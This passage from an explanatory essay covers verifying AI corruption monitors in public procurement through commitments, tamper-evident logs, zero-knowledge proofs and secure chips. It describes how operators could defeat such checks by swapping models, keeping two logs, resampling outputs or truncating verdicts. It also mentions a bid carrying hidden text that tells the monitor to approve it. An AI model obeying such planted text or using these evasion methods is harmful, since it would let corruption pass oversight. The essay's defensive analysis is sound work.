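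Relying on the same records is a worse problem because better software can't solve it. Suppose 5% of corrupt purchases never enter the official database. Two monitors that each independently miss 10% of the rest would together miss about 6% of all corrupt purchases, and a hundred would still miss 5%. Campaigners can help by collecting evidence that the buyer doesn't control, such as tips from staff or photographs showing that a road was never built.

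The rivals may also make a deal. A party in opposition nationally usually runs some town halls, so it could ignore the ministry's favourite supplier if the ministry ignored the party's. Adding seats wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the new members could join the deal. Open records are a better defence, because a losing bidder, a journalist or a student could then run a monitor without a seat. The supplier couldn't know how many people he had to bribe, much as suppliers in Ortner and Chassang's scheme don't know which inspectors will refuse a bribe.

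Finally, duplication costs money. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at around N times that of one, which is partly why few people outside safety-critical work adopted the method. It adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The benefit for monitoring is limited, because versions written by the same model may share its mistakes, and most of a monitor's cost is paying people to check its flags.

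A government could limit the cost by keeping one monitor for everyday purchases and adding rivals only for the largest contracts, where a bribe is most likely to be worth paying. The opposition and the campaigners would still need money for their monitors. If the state provides it, parliament should fix the amount for several years, as with the audit budget.

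## Proving which model gave the verdict

A government that relies on one monitor for its everyday purchases has to convince outsiders that the monitor in use is the one they tested. The operator could swap versions after an audit or edit the monitor's verdicts. Cryptography can expose both without forcing the operator to publish the model.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argued that technical tools can do more to keep automated decisions fair than insisting on transparency. According to the abstract of a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, the method works even when all or part of the decision rule is secret. Applied to a corruption monitor, it would have four steps:

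1. The operator publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its thresholds.
2. The operator enters every tender and every verdict in a tamper-evident log, which accepts new entries but reveals any change to old ones.
3. The operator attaches a proof that the committed monitor produced the verdict from the logged tender.
4. Outsiders check the proofs and compare their copies of the log.

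### Fixing the monitor in advance

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the operator publishes the monitor's hash on Monday and somebody edits the monitor on Tuesday, the edited monitor's hash won't match the published one.

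The commitment has to cover everything that can change a verdict. A hash of the model alone would miss an exemption in the system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment for commercial language models that covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its hidden prompts and its rule for picking each word. A procurement monitor's commitment would also need to cover its thresholds and the program that turns scanned documents into text.

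Hashing alone doesn't protect a short secret. If the monitor flags contracts with more than a certain number of amendments, a bidder can hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matches the published hash. The operator can prevent this by appending a long random number to the secret before hashing and showing the random number only to the auditor.

Each update needs a new commitment, which the monitor's keyholders could sign. The public would then see when the monitor changed, but not how. An auditor with a legal right of access could compare the old and new versions.

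### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Suppose an operator builds a hash tree from a log with four entries. He hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results to get a single top hash, which he publishes. To prove to a bidder that the third entry is in the log, he gives her the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. She hashes her own copy of the third entry, combines the result with the two hashes he gave her, and checks that she gets the published top hash.

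Two hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a tree of four, and each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are therefore enough for 2²⁰ entries, about 1.05 million. A monitor that logged 500 tenders a day would take more than five years to fill such a tree. With a similarly short list of hashes, the operator can prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's.

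But an operator can keep two logs. Suppose the monitor flags a tender and he wants to hide the flag. He shows a losing bidder a log that contains it, and shows the audit office one in which the monitor cleared the tender. Each log matches its own top hash, so neither party notices anything until they compare the two. The operator should have to sign every top hash, so that he can't dismiss one as a forgery. Every day, the audit office, a newspaper, a university and a bidders' association could each publish the top hash they receive.

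Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. A bank's website presents each visitor's browser with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used one to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities enter their certificates in public hash-tree logs. Site owners can check the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, another authority, had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission.

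Certificate Transparency makes false certificates hard to hide, though it doesn't prevent them. Much of its success is due to browsers. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed receipts from the logs, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to use them. A government could copy this by forbidding the treasury to pay for any contract whose tender has no log receipt. However, schemes for comparing copies of a log by exchanging top hashes never became widespread, and browsers instead rely largely on requiring receipts from more than one log.

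Some flags must stay secret for a while, because a supplier who reads about an investigation may destroy evidence. American courts have the same problem with sealed surveillance orders. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system in which judges post commitments to their sealed orders on a public ledger. Anyone can count the orders and later check that an unsealed order is the original. The design was a proof of concept, and MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. An audit office could similarly post a commitment to each secret flag, with a date for revealing it. If the office quietly dropped the case, everyone would see on that date that it had not opened the commitment.

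### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Proving that the committed model gave the verdict is harder. The verdict results from billions of multiplications, and an outsider who doesn't have the model can't repeat them. But checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it.

Suppose the operator multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and claims that the answer is C. The ordinary method takes 4,000³, or 64 billion, multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether

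A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 48 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the test detects the error at least half the time. After 20 tests with new random columns, a wrong answer has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all, and the checker has done about one sixty-seventh of the work of recomputing C.

Modern proof systems extend this idea to a whole model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover writes the calculation as a set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges then reduce a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover also hides the private values, so the checker learns that the claim is true without learning the model's weights.

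These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described them as requiring too much computation for models large enough to assess grant proposals. Two prototypes released in November have weakened that objection. One is FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic and several partners, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The other is Sable, presented as a tool for auditors in Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The table compares them with zkLLM, a 2024 system. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

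| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 13 billion | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 32 billion |
| Length of text in the test | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | about 110 | 44 |
| Size of the proof | under 0.2 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check the proof | about 2 seconds (for a 7-billion model) | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
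| Hides the model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The three systems ran on different chips, so their speeds are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is large. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model that FlashProve uses. At FlashProve's rate, this would take about nine seconds.

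Proving still takes much more computing than running the model. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own model. But a procurement monitor processes far less text than a popular chatbot. Sable needs 398 seconds to produce a proof for 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words. Proving 500 verdicts a day on tenders of that length would take about 55 hours of computing, which three graphics cards could handle. At the prices Solberg uses, this would cost about $50,000 a year, far less than the cost of the auditors who investigate the flags.

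### What could still go wrong with a valid proof

Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation to whoever checks them. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct a secret model, and a monitor that proved 500 verdicts a day would reach that number in 38 days. The leak doesn't matter for a model that anyone can download, but an operator with a secret model would need a proof that hides the weights.

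FlashProve hides them but handles only 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. The operator would have to split a longer tender into pieces, and could leave the incriminating clause out of all of them. The commitment should therefore include the rule for splitting documents. According to Solberg, a truncated reply also passes FlashProve's check as if it were complete. "The price is normal, but only one supplier can meet clause 7" could become "The price is normal". To prevent this, the monitor could end every verdict with a fixed closing word, and outsiders could reject any verdict without it.

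An operator can also exploit the fact that language models often pick their words partly at random. If a monitor would flag a tender seven times out of ten, an operator who can run it five times and keep the result he likes has an 83% chance of getting at least one clearance, complete with a valid proof. Sable can fix the random choices with a number that the client supplies. For a monitor, that number could come from a public lottery held after the tender enters the log. FlashProve avoids the problem by making no random choices, but an operator could still change a comma in the tender and try again. In either case, the log has to record the tender before the monitor reads it.

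Both systems also prove calculations in whole numbers, while language models normally use decimal arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware and software. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Sable's whole-number model picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time, and scored 81.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. An audit office would therefore have to test the whole-number version and use it for its verdicts.

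Finally, somebody has to check the proof software. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and working code all match. Checking this software is much easier than auditing the AI monitor itself, because the code is public and anyone can write a second program to check the same proofs. FlashProve comes with two such checkers, which agreed on every test proof.

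### Proving how the model learned

A commitment doesn't show whether a model was trained well or whether its developer built in hidden behaviour, so some proofs also cover training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer publishes hashes of the training data and the finished weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the data or the weights and receive only the answer and a proof that it is correct.

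This could help with the selective labels problem. Without seeing any contracts, an auditor could find out what share of each ministry's contracts in the training data had been investigated. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes similar work in which a developer proves that its training data have certain statistical properties. A law could then require, for example, that at least 5% of the examples from every ministry come from random audits.

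ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. It does not protect against someone manipulating the data beforehand. If investigators had spared the health ministry for years, the proof would still correctly confirm that the model was trained on their skewed records.

### Proving only part of the work

Some researchers save time by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test in which the prover divided a small model's calculation into 47 pieces and committed to the values at every boundary between them. It then proved two fixed pieces and five drawn at random from the other 45. This took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. The method is better at detecting repeated tampering than a single instance. If an operator tampered with one of the 45 pieces subject to the random draw, the check would detect it only 11% of the time.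 If he did this with 20 tenders, the chance of detecting it at least once would be about 91%.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a pass of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But the proof has to include the weights along the path, so it is a poor choice for a secret model.

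Song's system also uses spot checks, and hides both the weights and the prompts. Under its default settings, a response can pass even if somebody has replaced just under half of its tokens. This is reasonable for the system's main purpose, catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, because such a switch affects nearly the whole calculation. But a corrupt operator may need to change only one word, from "suspicious" to "clear". Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee, so a monitor's final verdict always needs a full check.

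### Trusting a chip instead

Attestation is much faster. The maker of a secure chip puts a secret key in it. When the operator starts the monitor, the chip hashes the program and signs a statement that it is running the program with that hash. An outsider can check the signature with the maker's public key and compare the hash with the operator's published commitment. According to figures Song cites, running a language model this way on a leading Nvidia chip reduces its output by only 2.9% to 15.4%.

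*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the method to safety tests of AI models. Outsiders can verify that a particular model took a particular test and that nobody altered the results, while the model and the test data stay confidential. The researchers acknowledge that this still depends on trusted hardware providers.

That dependence is a serious weakness. In 2025 researchers broke protections of this kind on chips from several major manufacturers. Anyone who stole a chip's key could sign false statements about any program. The operator has the best opportunity to attack the chip because it is in his building. A government could have the monitor hosted by a body with no interest in its tenders, but the government would still have to trust the manufacturer and, in most countries, a foreign government with power over that manufacturer.

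*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, spot checks suit a high volume of work, and secure chips suit cases where people are willing to trust the hardware. A monitor could use a secure chip to attest every verdict and produce a full proof for some. Proving a random 1% would be too few, because if an operator faked ten verdicts in a year, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Letting every losing bidder demand a proof for the tender she lost would help much more, since she has a good reason to look for a fake.

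### Inspecting records that auditors may not read

An AI could also inspect records that are too confidential for an outside auditor, and release only its verdict. Suppose a defence ministry refuses to show anyone its contract for a radar system. The ministry and the audit office agree on a model and one question, such as whether the specification excludes every supplier but one. The model reads the contract on a sealed computer and answers yes or no, then the computer erases the contract. Attestation shows both sides that the agreed model ran and that the program could send out only that answer.

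This has an advantage over sending in a human inspector with a security clearance, who can't forget what he has read and could sell it years later. It would also weaken a common excuse for secrecy. For example, this kind of inspection could have tested the contracts that AKSHI classified, without publishing any of them. The model's supplier also has secrets to protect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces tools meant to secure both the company's model weights and its users' data.

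Even yes-or-no answers reveal information. If the audit office could ask any yes-or-no question it liked, it could find a secret price of up to €1 million to the nearest euro in 20 questions, by halving the range each time. A written explanation could reveal far more. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions and how many there will be before the inspection starts.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the ministry can't publish the contract to defend itself, and if it wrongly answers "no", nobody outside will know. A judge with a security clearance could reread a random sample of the contracts, including those the model cleared. This brings back a human who could leak, but the judge would see only a few contracts instead of all of them.

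### A forged tender with a valid proof

Suppose an official wants to give a road contract to a friend whose company has never built a road. The friend forges a certificate for an earlier project and arranges two higher bids from companies that he secretly controls. At nine in the morning the official enters the documents in the system. The monitor sees three bidders, a qualified winner and a normal price, and clears the tender. An outsider then checks everything:

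| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The monitor is the approved version | Whether its objective is fair |
| Log | Nobody has changed the documents since nine o'clock | Whether they were true at nine o'clock, and whether the official held any back |
| Proof | The approved monitor cleared the tender on the basis of those documents | What it would have concluded from honest ones |

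Every check succeeds, and the friend gets the contract. He may cite the proof if a reporter asks questions. The government should therefore describe the proof as evidence that the monitor ran correctly, and never as evidence that the tender was free of corruption.

The log makes the forgery riskier. If an investigator later checks with the town that supposedly commissioned the earlier road, the friend can't replace the certificate with a better one or claim he submitted something else. The government can also require issuers to sign certificates digitally. The friend would then have to steal the town's signing key or bribe the town clerk. If he bribed the clerk, the false certificate would carry a genuine signature, and the monitor would accept it.

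A supplier might also hide text in a bid that tells the model to approve it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* treats this as an important difference from safety testing, where auditors choose the questions, because grant applicants control what the model reads. If the hidden text worked, the proof would still be valid, since the committed model would have read the bid and cleared it.

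Withheld records are a separate problem. If the treasury pays only when shown a log receipt, an official can't easily leave out a whole tender, but he can leave out an annex that contradicts the specification. Bidders can catch some omissions by hashing their own files and checking the log for each hash, but they can't check for an internal memo they have never seen.

A proof also doesn't show that the monitor looks for the right things. If its system prompt excuses any specification for which the buyer gives a technical reason, outsiders can verify that the monitor applied this exemption to every tender exactly as written. Kim (2017) made a similar objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Proofs are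 still useful, because voters who know that a published rule is the one in use can argue about the rule itself instead of whether the operator is secretly following another.

If the monitor had caught the friend because both losing bids came from the same computer, the flag would be in the log, with a date that nobody could change. An auditor might still never open the file. A law could require the operator to log every later step as well. Anyone could then list the unanswered flags, but a government that didn't mind the embarrassment could go on ignoring them.
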